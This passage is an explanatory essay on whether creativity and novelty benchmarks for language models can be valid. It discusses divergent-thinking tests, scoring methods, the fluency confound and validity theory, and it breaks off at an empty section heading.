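# Whether creativity and novelty benchmarks for language models can be valid

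## The tests, the benchmarks and what validity means

A creativity benchmark for language models pairs a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers on originality, variety or inventiveness. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text piece by piece using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Some of these benchmarks are psychological tests that researchers now give to models as well as to people. Others are new, and score short stories, scientific research proposals, or the variety among many answers to one question. Psychologists have debated what scores on the older tests mean for about seventy years, and most of their disputes, over what to count, whom to compare and how a test relates to actual creative work, also apply to the new ones.

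### What counts as creative

Under the standard definition in psychology, something is creative if it is both novel and appropriate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines novelty as how uncommon, different or surprising a solution is. It calls appropriateness "effectiveness", meaning that the solution suits the task or that people value it. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger looked for the origin of the definition and credited Morris Stein, who in 1953 required that some group find the new work "tenable or useful or satisfying". This requirement excludes nonsense such as a random string of letters, which is almost certainly new but not creative.

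Philosophers are less settled, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) shows. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird deny that creativity requires value. They argue that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it kills its victims too quickly to torture them. Berys Gaut and several others add a requirement that an agent made the thing, so a unique and beautiful snowflake does not count. If they are right, a score that depends only on a model's output cannot show by itself that the model is creative. Benchmark builders mostly avoid this dispute by assessing only products. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), which compares several creativity tests across 55 models, does so explicitly.

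Novelty also depends on whom an idea is new to. The philosopher Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in history, and holds that only the first kind of novelty is essential to creativity. By that standard, Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first, because Newton did not know of Leibniz's work. Anyone who scores originality has to make a similar decision by choosing a reference sample, the earlier answers or texts against which a new answer counts as rare. For people, the sample is usually the other test-takers' answers. For a language model, it might be answers from a group of people or from other models, or the web pages on which the model trained.

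The standard definition of creativity requires both novelty and appropriateness but doesn't specify how to combine them. Kim and Runco observe in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that researchers have had trouble turning it into a scoring rule. Most of the tests below deal with this by measuring novelty and checking appropriateness only lightly or not at all.

### Divergent and convergent thinking

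The modern tests go back to J. P. Guilford, who in his 1950 presidential address to the American Psychological Association urged his colleagues to study creativity. He later made divergent thinking central to the subject, meaning the production of many different answers to an open question. Its counterpart, convergent thinking, means finding the one answer that fits, which is roughly what intelligence tests reward.

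E. Paul Torrance adapted Guilford's tasks for schoolchildren in Minnesota from the late 1950s, and the result became the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. He replaced Guilford's brick with tin cans and books because he thought children would find them easier to handle. Other researchers were still following up the first pupils fifty years later. Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan worried that ordinary test conditions turned creativity tests into intelligence tests. In their 1965 study, they gave children similar tasks as games with no time limit, and reported that creativity was then distinct from intelligence.

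After that finding, researchers also argued about test conditions, and the results were mixed. In one study, removing time limits did not improve pupils' scores on verbal tasks, which were highest under standard test conditions. Scores on drawing tasks were highest when pupils took the work home. Treffinger, Renzulli and Feldhusen (1971) reviewed two decades of this literature in *Problems in the Assessment of Creative Thinking* and were not encouraged. They wrote that, for lack of a shared theory, each test "mirrors the particular set of beliefs and preconceptions of its developer". By 1959, one psychologist had already listed more than a hundred definitions of creativity. Treffinger and his colleagues thought divergent thinking was probably necessary for creative problem-solving, but not sufficient.

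### Four tests, with answers

The best known of Guilford's tasks is the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), in which people list unusual uses for a common object. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, gave Australian students two minutes each for a brick, a paper clip, a newspaper, an ice tray and a rubber band, and told them to list "as many (and varied) uses as you can". Many students wrote that they would tie up their hair with the rubber band, but very few thought of using it as dental floss.

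The Torrance Tests have a verbal form and a figural one. In a typical verbal item, the test-taker works out what would follow from some impossible event. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an item of this type for language models: "What might be the consequences if humans suddenly lost the ability to sleep?" One might answer that hotels would lose most of their business, or that schools could teach in shifts around the clock. On the figural form, a child turns a few stray lines into a picture and gives it a title. A single curve might become the back of a cat.

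Olson and colleagues wanted a test that was quicker to score than either, and devised the Divergent Association Task (DAT). The test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, in all their meanings and uses, which takes most people about a minute and a half. Only the first seven valid words count, and the other three are spares in case of misspellings. A computer scores the test without a human judge. It looks up an embedding for each word, a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which the word appears, so that words with similar contexts have similar lists. The score is the average semantic distance between the words' embeddings. One participant named *arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg* and *body*, and scored 50, which is poor. *Bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes* and *tree* scored 78, about the average, and *hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets,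 tomato* and *violin* scored 95.

The fourth test, the Remote Associates Test (RAT), is based on Sarnoff Mednick's theory that creative people connect ideas that lie far apart in memory. Each item lists three words, and the test-taker must find a fourth that goes with all of them. For *cottage, swiss* and *cake*, the answer is *cheese*. Since every item has one correct answer, the RAT tests convergent thinking, although Mednick designed it to find creative people.

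### Fluency, flexibility, originality, elaboration

Psychologists have mostly used four measures to score open-ended tests such as the AUT. Fluency is the number of acceptable answers. Flexibility is the number of different categories they fall into. Originality is how unusual they are, and elaboration is how much detail they contain.

The rubber band shows how this works in practice. Olson and colleagues gave points for originality according to how many people in the same sample had the same idea:

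| Answer | Share of the sample with the same answer | Originality points |
|---|---|---|
| Tie up hair | over 10% | 0 |
| String | 3 to 10% | 1 |
| Tourniquet | 1 to 3% | 2 |
| Dental floss | under 1% | 3 |

A student who wrote down all four would have a fluency of 4 and, if a scorer simply adds the points, an originality of 6. Flexibility takes more judgement. Under the same study's rules, tying plastic bags and grouping wires both count as tying things together, while erasing pencil marks and gripping bottles are separate categories, so the hair and string uses look like one category. A rater could also put the tourniquet there, for a flexibility of 2, or call it a medical use, for a flexibility of 3. Elaboration would go up if the student explained how to cut the band and wax it before flossing.

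Adding up points favors people who give more answers, because they have more chances to hit on a rare one. Researchers call this the fluency confound. One alternative is to average the scores. *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials* describes an experiment in which three raters scored every suggested use for a pen from 1 to 5 for originality, and the experimenters divided each person's total by the number of answers. Two studies can therefore both publish an "AUT originality score" but measure quite different things. The set of four measures is not fixed either. The current verbal form of the Torrance Tests has dropped elaboration, though the figural form keeps it.

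### Five kinds of benchmark for language models

Giving models the human tests takes the least work, since the items and scoring rules already exist. For CreativityPrism, for example, Hou and colleagues assembled eight tasks, including the AUT, the DAT and Torrance-type questions, and ran 17 models through them. Other researchers have written variants for models. The Conditional DAT, for instance, requires all ten nouns to relate to a cue word, so it measures some of the appropriateness that the original DAT leaves out.

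A second approach measures how much of a model's writing overlaps with existing text, mostly from the web. The Creativity Index, which CreativityPrism also includes, checks a model's output for short runs of consecutive words that also occur in the part of its training text that researchers can trace. Less overlap counts as more novelty. The index detects copying that is more or less word for word, so an unoriginal plot in new wording would score well.

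Other benchmarks measure variety across repeated samples. NoveltyBench consists of requests that have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle" or a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. The researchers give a model the same request repeatedly, and an answer that is functionally equivalent to an earlier one earns less credit. Schapiro and colleagues call this kind of variety distributional creativity, as opposed to point creativity, the originality of a single answer. The distinction hardly arises when a person takes a test once, but it matters for a model because millions of people may ask it for the same thing.

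Studies may differ in the temperature they use and in whether their models have had instruction tuning. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each next word. At zero the model picks the most likely word, and higher values give unlikely words a better chance. Hou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.75 for most tasks, whereas Schapiro and colleagues ran the DAT at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Instruction tuning is further training, after a model has learned from raw text, that teaches it to follow requests as an assistant would.

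Creative writing has to be judged by a person or a model. EQ-Bench Creative Writing has 32 prompts chosen to be hard for models in areas such as humour and romance. Its LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, is one of Anthropic's Claude models. The judge compares stories two at a time against nine criteria, and the wins and losses produce a rating like a chess player's. Chatbot Arena's creative-writing ranking uses similar pairwise contests, but ordinary users write the prompts and vote on the replies.

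Research ideas are the newest of the five areas. In LiveIdeaBench, the model receives a single keyword from one of 18 scientific disciplines and proposes a research idea. A panel of LLM judges scores the idea on originality, feasibility, clarity, flexibility and fluency.

Some of those words come from the Torrance Tests but have changed meaning. For Guilford and Torrance, fluency was the number of ideas a person produced. In LiveIdeaBench, it measures whether the response contains a usable idea. Hou and colleagues describe it as the ability to produce coherent, well-formed responses, and classify it as an aspect of quality. A model's high fluency score may therefore have nothing to do with how many ideas it produced.

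### Reliability and validity

Suppose a teacher measures the height of every pupil in a primary school. If she measures them again the next morning, or a colleague does so with another tape, the figures will be almost the same. This is called reliability, meaning that repeating a measurement gives the same score. If she then uses the heights to rank the pupils by how well they read, the ranking will look surprisingly good, because the taller children are mostly older, and older children read better. Her measurements are accurate, but she is wrong to conclude from them how well each pupil reads.

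Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score, so it belongs to the interpretation and not to the test alone. People's heights, for example, are excellent evidence of who can reach a high shelf but poor evidence for many other conclusions. This way of thinking owes most to Samuel Messick, an American psychologist who had written on the assessment of creativity in the 1960s. In 1989 he defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, later turned the idea into something like a procedure. One writes down the assumptions that lead from the answers to the conclusion, such as that the scoring rule is sound, that other questions on another day would give a similar score, and that the score has some bearing on performance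 outside the test. Then one looks for evidence on each, starting with the least certain. On this view, calling the DAT valid is incomplete without saying for which claim and which population.

Reliability comes early in Kane's chain, and a test can be much more reliable in some ways than in others. Researchers usually express reliability as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that one score does not help predict the other. Olson and colleagues had two raters score the AUT, and the raters agreed almost perfectly on fluency (0.99 or better) but less well on originality (0.64 to 0.89, depending on the sample). When 50 people took the DAT twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.73. Agreement between different questions of the same type can be much lower. According to Barbot (2018), in *The Dynamics of Creative Ideation*, a person's fluency on one object often correlates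 with their fluency on another at only 0.30 to 0.40. Someone who has many ideas about a brick may have few about a newspaper, and a test that uses only one object cannot distinguish that person from a generally fluent one.

Evidence for an interpretation comes in three main kinds. Psychologists call the quality they hope to measure the construct. The most common first step is to check that a new test agrees with older measures of the same construct, and the case for the DAT began this way. In Olson and colleagues' first sample, DAT scores correlated with AUT originality at 0.32. The correlation rose to 0.50 when two raters kept only the 57 of 141 participants who seemed to have followed the instructions and used no special strategy. That is respectable for this field, where established tests agree with each other no better. But its value as evidence depends on what the AUT measures.

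A test should also not agree too closely with measures of something else. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske put this requirement alongside the first in 1959, and creativity tests have nearly always been compared with intelligence. Treffinger and colleagues thought that research on this distinction had crowded out other questions. For language models the rival explanation is general capability, which researchers often estimate from a model's accuracy on a broad examination called MMLU-Pro. The Parallel Association Chain Evaluation, a test in which models produce chains of associated words, correlates with rankings of creative writing at about 0.74, but it also correlates with general capability at about 0.66. Treating the first correlation as evidence that the test measures creativity could therefore repeat the teacher's mistake, with capability in place of age. Schapiro and colleagues address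 this by computing specificity, which is how well a test predicts the part of a result that general capability does not already predict.

The third kind of evidence is whether scores predict a criterion, meaning an outside result. Few people would care about uses for a brick if the answers had no connection with inventions, novels or good ideas at work. Good criteria are hard to find. When researchers asked teachers and classmates to name the most creative pupils, they mostly got the names of those with the highest grades or IQs. Studies of eminent adults produce detailed portraits of creative people, but Treffinger and colleagues pointed out that traits visible in a successful architect at forty may not have been there at school. Judging actual products seems the most direct method, but the judgements tend to be unreliable. Models produce work quickly and in any quantity, so Schapiro and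 colleagues could check creativity tests against seven benchmarks of writing, variety and ideas. But in one of those seven, EQ-Bench, another language model judges each story, and a criterion of that sort needs evidence of its own validity.

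## Choosing the claim a creativity score should support

Kane's procedure starts by stating the conclusion that a score should support, and people who report creativity scores often skip that step. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes a research team's 2023 claim that "AI is more creative than humans". This could mean that a chatbot listed rarer uses for a brick than a group of volunteers did, or that it would write a better novel than most novelists.

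People usually use creativity scores to claim one of four things: that one model is more creative than another, that models are more creative than people, that a model will produce new and useful work in a particular field, or that a model's answers vary. Good evidence for one of these claims may not support another at all.

### Rankings and forecasts

If one model is more creative than another, the ranking should hold under changes that have nothing to do with creativity, such as rewording the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports originality scores for several models under ten versions of a prompt, including one that gave the model a persona and one that altered the formatting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.48 with the altered formatting and 4.26 with the persona. That gap is larger than the gap between the overall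 averages of Gemini 3 Pro (4.06) and Gemma 3 27B (3.42). Claude beat GPT 5.2 by 0.48 with the persona and lost to it by 0.17 with the altered formatting, so which of the two ranked higher depended on the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro, however, scored above Claude under all ten versions, so it has a fair claim to the higher rank, at least on this test.

A different test of the same quality could still overturn that order, and so could controlling for general capability, if doing so removed the gap.

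Comparing models with people adds a harder requirement, measurement invariance, which means that equally creative people and models must have the same expected score. Schapiro and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the DAT, the ten-nouns test, meets this requirement. They wrote a simple program that picks words by embedding distance alone, and it scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and language models averaged 81.1. The program isn't creative, so a high DAT score can come from something other than creativity, and a language model might get its score in a similar way.

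The choice of judge can also decide the result. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 short stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum with 100 that five language models had written. Human raters, who did not know which were which, gave the people's stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the models' stories 3.27, a difference that chance could easily produce. An LLM judge gave them 4.90 and 5.00, and that difference was statistically significant. Even the human ratings support only a narrow claim, because the people's stories came from forum users, not professional authors, and answered different prompts from the models' stories.

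The claim that a score predicts the quality of a model's work in a particular field probably matters most to a laboratory or publisher deciding whether to use the model. It needs evidence that models with higher scores do better work in that field, as judged by people who know it. If chemists find the top-scoring model's research proposals stale, the prediction has failed for chemistry, even if the model listed good uses for a brick on the test. Runco (2025), in *The Misleading Definition of Creativity Suggested by AI*, makes the same point about a study in which generative AI scored above the 90th percentile on the Torrance Tests. He regards those tests as estimates of creative potential, for people as well as machines, and says that a score reliably describes only the sample of behaviour that produced it.

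"New" in this claim also has to mean new to the field. Raters can report only what is new to them, and a chemist who finds an idea original may not know the paper it comes from. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, call this B-novelty, for novelty in the eye of the beholder, and add it to Boden's two kinds. *Creative Priming* (2026) sets aside novelty to the world and covers only ideas that are new to the model, partly on the ground that the gap between what is new to the model and what is new to the world is shrinking as models absorb more of what people have written. That may be reasonable for a study of prompting, but it would not show that an idea is new to the field.

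### One answer or many

The last of the four claims, that a model's answers vary, is about distributional creativity rather than the point creativity of a single answer. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) defines a computable measure of each. Let *d* be any measure of how much two answers differ. The novelty of an answer is its distance *d* from the closest answer in a reference sample. The diversity of a model is the expected value of *d* between two answers drawn independently from the model for the same prompt. Suppose a model, asked for a riddle, tells the same one nine times out of ten and a second one otherwise, and let *d* be 0 for the same riddle and 1 for a different one. Its diversity is 0.18, the chance that two tries produce different riddles. A model that is equally likely to tell any of ten riddles has a diversity of 0.90. Diversity doesn't measure whether the riddles are good or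 new, so the second model would still score higher if its ten riddles all came from the same children's book and the first model's usual riddle were brilliant.

Schapiro and colleagues found a real case much like the first model. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score of the models they tested, but it used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Anyone who saw only one answer would have thought it inventive. For this reason, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which concerns marketing, requires two kinds of variety from a model. It should offer different ideas for the same brief, and it should change its ideas when the brand or the audience changes. A model that offered every client the same ten slogans could meet the first requirement but would fail the second.

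To support a claim of variety, researchers need repeated samples, a rule for deciding when two answers count as the same, and a minimum standard of quality, since random words vary a great deal. The claim fails if the answers are paraphrases of each other or if the variety disappears under ordinary settings. Variety within one model's answers also doesn't establish variety across models. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that language models' responses to standard creativity tasks resemble each other more than people's do. Ten people using ten different models might therefore get less variety than any one model's diversity score suggests.

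### Process against product

Many philosophers and psychologists would object that none of these claims is about creativity, because creativity lies in how a work comes about. Gaut imagines somebody who walks through a studio and accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture. The person has not been creative, so Gaut concludes that creativity requires intention.

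Runco applies this to language models. In his view they have no self to express, no intentions and no interest of their own in a problem, and they do not look for problems unless prompted. He calls what they do "artificial creativity" or "pseudo-creativity". *Review of: "The Hard Problems of AI"* (Runco, 2025) describes two students. One hands in polished work that he plagiarised, and the other hands in rougher work that she thought out herself. A teacher who looks only at the pages will give the plagiarist the better grade.

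Franceschelli and Musolesi considered it "easy" in principle to supply some of what language models lacked in 2023, such as a way of checking their own drafts. They considered intention and self-awareness the "hard" problem. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, they later judge that agents, systems in which a model can use tools, look at the result and try again, have dealt with most of the easy problems. They conclude that agents are creative to some extent if one looks only at outputs. On the stricter view, agents still lack motivation of their own, learning that carries over from one task to the next, and intentions. Kharkhurin and Corazza (2026), in *The authenticity gap*, likewise see generative AI as a tool and collaborator without the experience behind human creativity.

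Boden's position leaves more room for measurement, because a benchmark builder can accept it and still score outputs. Bringsjord's review lists four questions around which she built her argument. She gave a guarded yes to whether computers could ever appear creative. She answered "probably not" to whether they could really be creative, but she thought this question was beside the point and left it to her final chapter. Later, in *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) called it a philosophical question with no clear answer.

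Pearson and colleagues offer the best reply to the objection itself. They accept that the paint-spiller is not creative but deny that this is for lack of intention. On their account, creativity is an ability, and one lucky accident is not evidence of an ability. Intentions matter because they are a good sign that someone could do it again. Repeated success is another sign, provided that the results are not random and do not merely repeat one another. They argue that if a black box kept producing masterpieces, people would call it creative without knowing anything about its intentions. They also cite the growing use of the phrase "creative AI" in books and newspapers, but this is weak support because, as they admit, the phrase may sometimes be used to deny that AI is creative.

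Tests of people do not observe the process either. Runco himself says that processes can only be inferred from output. For people the inference is fairly safe, because testers already know roughly how people come up with ideas. Testers know much less about language models, and this matters even to someone who cares only about results. Schapiro and colleagues list three ways in which a model might earn a high DAT score. It might have memorised a list of distant words, run something like their word-picking program internally, or have a general capacity for connecting distant ideas, and only the last should help it write a story.

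So the objection defeats the claim that models are more creative than people, if that means models do what creative people do, but not claims about products, such as that readers found the models' stories about as creative as the forum users'. It also doesn't affect rankings of models if they compare only products. Forecasts are still possible, but they need direct evidence from the field in question, because we can't tell from the score alone which of the three mechanisms produced it. The objection doesn't affect the claim that a model's answers vary, since that claim isn't about process. Pearson and colleagues would count such variety, if the answers were also good, as part of the evidence for creative ability.

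### Whether there is a general creativity

The psychologist John Baer raises a more damaging objection to any single creativity score. In *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution* (2008), he argues that tests of general creativity can never be valid because they "purport to measure something that doesn't exist". His evidence comes from studies in which the same people make several kinds of thing, such as poems, stories and collages, and experts rate the creativity of each. People who do well at one are hardly more likely than anyone else to do well at another, and the small correlation between them tends to disappear once he allows for IQ. He compares creativity to expertise. Someone can be an expert in two or three subjects, but nobody is an expert in general, so a test of general expertise would make no sense.

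The Torrance Tests provide some of Baer's best evidence. In 1990 Torrance reported a correlation of only 0.06 between the verbal and figural forms, so a child's score on one is almost no help in predicting the score on the other. In *How Divergent Thinking Tests Mislead Us* (2011), Baer remarks that nobody would accept two uncorrelated IQ tests as measures of the same intelligence.

Other researchers have found a closer relationship. Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008), in *Rejoinder*, cite two studies that each found a correlation of 0.36 between the two forms. Jonathan Plucker used Torrance's data to estimate the correlation between the abilities underlying the two sets of scores, a method that is meant to remove measurement error. Clapham correlated the scores themselves. Measurement error usually lowers a raw correlation, so Clapham's result suggests a stronger link than Plucker's.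 But a correlation of 0.36 means that the two forms share only about 13% of their variance, and Silvia and his colleagues, who favour divergent thinking tests, agree that one form cannot replace the other.

Kyung Hee Kim, Runco and Nathan Kogan defend a general component, holding that broad traits help people to be creative in many fields. Plucker calls his view "(relatively) generalist" and thinks that both sides are partly right. Silvia and colleagues suggest that a general trait exists but matters only to beginners. A student with many ideas may write better first stories than a classmate with few, but established writers rely on planning, technique and knowledge of their subject. Most studies of creativity test schoolchildren and undergraduates, so if Silvia and colleagues are right, these studies would tend to detect the trait but not its limits. Their suggestion is plausible, though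 they offer it as a hypothesis for others to test.

Very low correlations may also be misleading. Barbot's figures showed that people's fluency varies a good deal from one object to another, even within a single type of task. If performance is that unstable, a study that collects one poem and one collage per person could miss a modest general ability. Baer concedes that the question is unresolved and that there might be a hierarchy, with a few general factors at the top and many specific skills below.

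Language models do not have to choose between studying chemistry and studying verse, so none of this settles the matter for them. But the evidence on models so far gives little support to the idea of one general creativity. Schapiro and colleagues found that rankings in creative writing rise with general capability, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.87 on three benchmarks. On two benchmarks of variety, the correlation with capability was negative, at −0.59 and −0.32. After accounting for capability, no test they tried predicted more than one kind of creative work. If a single quality were behind all of these, it should have shown up more clearly in the results.

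The claim that one model is "more creative" than another, or than people, therefore fails unless it names the kind of work. The claim that a model writes more original short stories can hold even if Baer is entirely right. A forecast about one field also meets his objection, as long as the test comes from that field or researchers have checked it there. The claim about variety needs the same restriction, because a model that can write many different riddles may produce only one idea for a smartwatch.

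### Waiting for the field

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi placed creativity outside the individual. As Franceschelli and Musolesi summarise his account, people produce work from what they know of a domain, such as painting or physics. The field, meaning its critics, practitioners and public, decides which works to promote and keep. Those works change the domain, which the next generation then builds on. If an idea becomes creative only when a field accepts it, a score given when the idea is produced cannot establish whether it is creative.

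*Computer Models of Creativity* gives the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Vincent van Gogh, who both died before their work was accepted. Boden's explanation is that the most radical kind of creativity, which she calls transformational, breaks some of the rules by which people currently judge. Contemporaries can more easily assess the other two kinds, which are combining familiar ideas and exploring an existing style. A panel of judges is therefore likely to be at its worst on the ideas that people later admire most. Delay can also make an answer look less novel, since one that was new when a model gave it stops being new once it is widely known.

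Runco objects that Csikszentmihalyi's account leaves out everyday creativity, ideas that are new only to the person who has them, and potential that has not yet produced anything. A girl who works out for herself a trick that every mathematician knows has done something creative, even though no field will ever judge it. Baer replies more practically that a consensus of independent experts is imperfect but is still "the best possible assessment of creativity at a given time", and that Nobel Prizes are decided the same way.

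Fields differ in how quickly such judgements go out of date. Boden considers the criteria for science relatively stable, despite some bitter disputes, and those for art and fashion much less so. A forecast that a model will have good ideas in materials science is therefore easier to support than a forecast that it will write poems people still read in fifty years. The claim that a model's answers vary does not need the field's approval, beyond a judgement that the answers are acceptable, because anyone can measure variation by counting how often an answer such as "quasar" appears.

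A creativity score can support a ranking of models or a comparison with people if the claim states when the ratings were made and who made them. For example, a report could claim that in spring 2026, twenty working chemists who did not know the source of each proposal rated model A's proposals as more original than model B's and no less feasible. If chemists in 2036 disagree, that claim will still be true, and researchers will have learned that judgments can differ between panels of chemists.

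## Fixing the number and length of answers

Suppose that the twenty chemists receive forty proposals from model A and ten from model B, and that every proposal has a 10% chance of being original. Model B's batch has a 65% chance of including at least one original proposal (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and model A's has a 98.5% chance. A chemist who judges each batch by its best proposal will tend to favour model A, although the two models are equally inventive. Psychologists encountered this problem decades ago when testing people, because the AUT and the verbal Torrance Tests let everyone give as many answers as they can.

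### Why a summed score follows fluency

A summed originality score is the number of answers a person gives multiplied by the average points per answer. Assume that fluent people's answers are on average exactly as good as everyone else's. Let T be the group's mean fluency and H its mean summed score, and let s_T and s_H be the standard deviations, which measure how widely people spread around each mean. An answer then earns H/T points on average, so each additional answer raises a person's expected sum by H/T. This is the slope of the line that predicts summed scores from fluency. To turn a slope into a correlation, one multiplies it by the ratio of the two standard deviations:

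r = (H/T) × (s_T/s_H)

Suppose the members of a group give 8 answers on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and their summed scores average 4, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Each answer then earns half a point on average, and the correlation between the number of answers and the summed score is 0.5 × 4/2.5, or 0.80. The quality of ideas does vary in this group. Points per answer have a standard deviation of about 0.17 across people, so one person might earn a third of a point per answer and another two-thirds. Even so, fluency alone accounts for 64% of the variance in the summed scores. If everyone's answers were equally good, the standard deviation of the summed scores would be 2 and the correlation would be 1.

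*Understanding the confounding effect of fluency in divergent thinking scores* (Forthmann, Szardenings and Holling, 2018) calls a correlation of this kind artifactual. A correlation of 0.80 between fluency and summed originality therefore does not by itself show whether fluent people have better ideas. The formula gives the correlation to expect if their ideas are no better.

### Seventy-seven percent shared

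Wallach and Kogan gave one point for every answer that nobody else in the sample had thought of. Within a few years, other researchers noticed that these points closely followed the number of answers, or fluency, and Hocevar confirmed it in two papers in 1979. *A snapshot of creativity* (Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum, 2009) cites a later reanalysis of Wallach and Kogan's data, which found a correlation of 0.89 between underlying fluency and underlying uniqueness. In the publisher's 2008 norms for the Torrance Tests, which come from a large sample, the median correlation between originality and fluency on the verbal form is 0.88, so the two scores share about 77% of their variance.

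Torrance and others answered that creative people do have a lot of ideas. Guilford had already argued that, other things being equal, someone who produces more ideas per minute has a better chance of producing a significant one. This is a fair defence of the summed score if the claim is about how many original ideas a person will produce in ten minutes. But counting the answers would support that claim nearly as well with much less work, and some researchers report only fluency.

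In 2008 Silvia and his colleagues proposed a different remedy, top-two scoring. Students had three minutes to think of creative uses for an object, then circled the two they considered best. Three raters marked every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which the student had circled, and only the two circled answers counted toward the score. The correlation with fluency was modest and occasionally negative.

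Several psychologists replied in the same journal. Kim defended the Torrance Tests, noting that some of the figural tasks already control the number of answers. Runco recommended giving points to any answer that fewer than 5% or 10% of people share, and argued that originality scores still contain reliable information after statistically controlling for fluency. In their rejoinder, Silvia and colleagues objected that each extra answer is another chance to get under the 5% cutoff. They also thought that a correlation near 0.90 between originality and fluency leaves too little independent variance for statistical control to work. They are right about the arithmetic, since most of the remaining 23% of the variance could be measurement error. They conceded that their evidence for the new method's validity came from only a few studies, and agreed with Kim that instructing people to be creative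 is essential.

### Six ways to combine the answers

Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, list uses for a brick, and a rater scores each use from 1 to 5. Ana's four uses score 5, 4, 2 and 1. Ben's ten uses score 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1.

| Method | Ana | Ben | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 26 | Most of the distinction between good ideas and many ideas |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.6 | Credit for having more ideas; every ordinary addition lowers the score |
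| Maximum | 5 | 4 | The evidence in all the other answers; long lists still get more chances |
| Top two | 4.5 | 4.0 | The same as the maximum, but less severely |
| Top three | 3.7 | 4.0 | The same again, and it excludes anyone with fewer than three answers |
| Whole set | one mark | one mark | Any record of which answers earned the mark; the rater sees how long the list is |

Ana wins under the average, the maximum and the top two, and Ben wins under the sum and the top three. Both results are legitimate, because "who has the best idea?" and "who has the most good ideas?" are different questions.

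Scoring methods that use more answers are more reliable. Benedek and colleagues (2013) gave people three AUT-type tasks and three that asked for examples of a category. They measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the tasks rank people more similarly. Alpha reached 0.87 for average scoring but stayed below 0.60 for maximum scoring, which uses only one answer per task. Barbot points out that average scores are also less reliable for people who give few answers, because they have less opportunity to show their originality.

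The evidence on validity is less consistent. Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum compared top-two scoring with whole-set ("snapshot") scoring on the same lists from 226 students. Personality traits, chiefly openness to experience and low conscientiousness, explained 48.3% of the variance in the top-two scores but only 15.5% in the snapshot scores. Snapshot scoring needed far fewer ratings, 1,356 against 9,672. Saretzki, Andrae and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments*, tested the same family of methods on 300 people recruited online, measuring validity by correlations with everyday creative behaviour, belief in one's own creativity, and openness. Snapshot scoring and a form of maximum scoring that used three ideas did at least as well as the other methods. Reliability generally rose with the number of answers included, and three was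 the fewest that gave acceptable results.

The two studies disagree about whole-set scoring, but scores based on two or three good answers did well in both. Neither study used expert judgements of finished creative work as an outside measure, so the results are more a comparison of scoring methods than evidence that any of them predicts creativity.

Forthmann, Karwowski and Beaty, in *Don't Throw the "Bad" Ideas Away!*, argue that researchers can score people on their best answers and keep the reliability that comes from using all of them. Their method ranks each person's answers from most to least original, numbers the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and fits a line to the originality scores across the ranks. The line's height at rank 0 estimates how original the person's best idea is, and its slope shows how uneven the ideas are. This estimate is steadier than a single top score because it uses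 every answer. Numbering the first two ranks 0 turns it into a top-two score. In two datasets, one scored by semantic distance and the other by human raters, such scores could be more reliable than the ordinary average. The method doesn't give everyone the same number of tries, however, so a person with ten answers still has more chances of a high first rank than a person with four.

### Models that never run out of time

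A person taking the AUT runs out of time or ideas. A language model can keep going for much longer, and when it stops depends mostly on its default behavior. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* tested twelve models with a prompt that asked for "all the original and creative ideas" they had for a plastic bottle, without giving a number. The choice of model explained 51% of the variance in the number of ideas, and the wording of the prompt explained only 4%. Gemini 3 Pro gave 13.7 ideas on average, while GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 each gave more than 150.

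Gemini also had the highest mean originality, 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the scores of its fourteen ideas would sum to about 56. Either GPT model would have a higher sum even if every one of its ideas got the lowest possible mark. Averaging instead favours a model that stops after fourteen good ideas over one that continues to 150. Gemini's ideas may well be better, but comparing fourteen ideas from one model with 150 from another is a poor way to test this.

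The number of ideas a model gives also varies with the kind of task. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to push models away from obvious ideas, found that briefs for inventing products produced the most novel ideas but fewer of them, while familiar creativity tests, which models have probably seen in training, produced more ideas, but less novel ones. A benchmark that adds up results from both kinds of task will therefore give extra weight to the familiar tests.

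#### Counting until the answers fail

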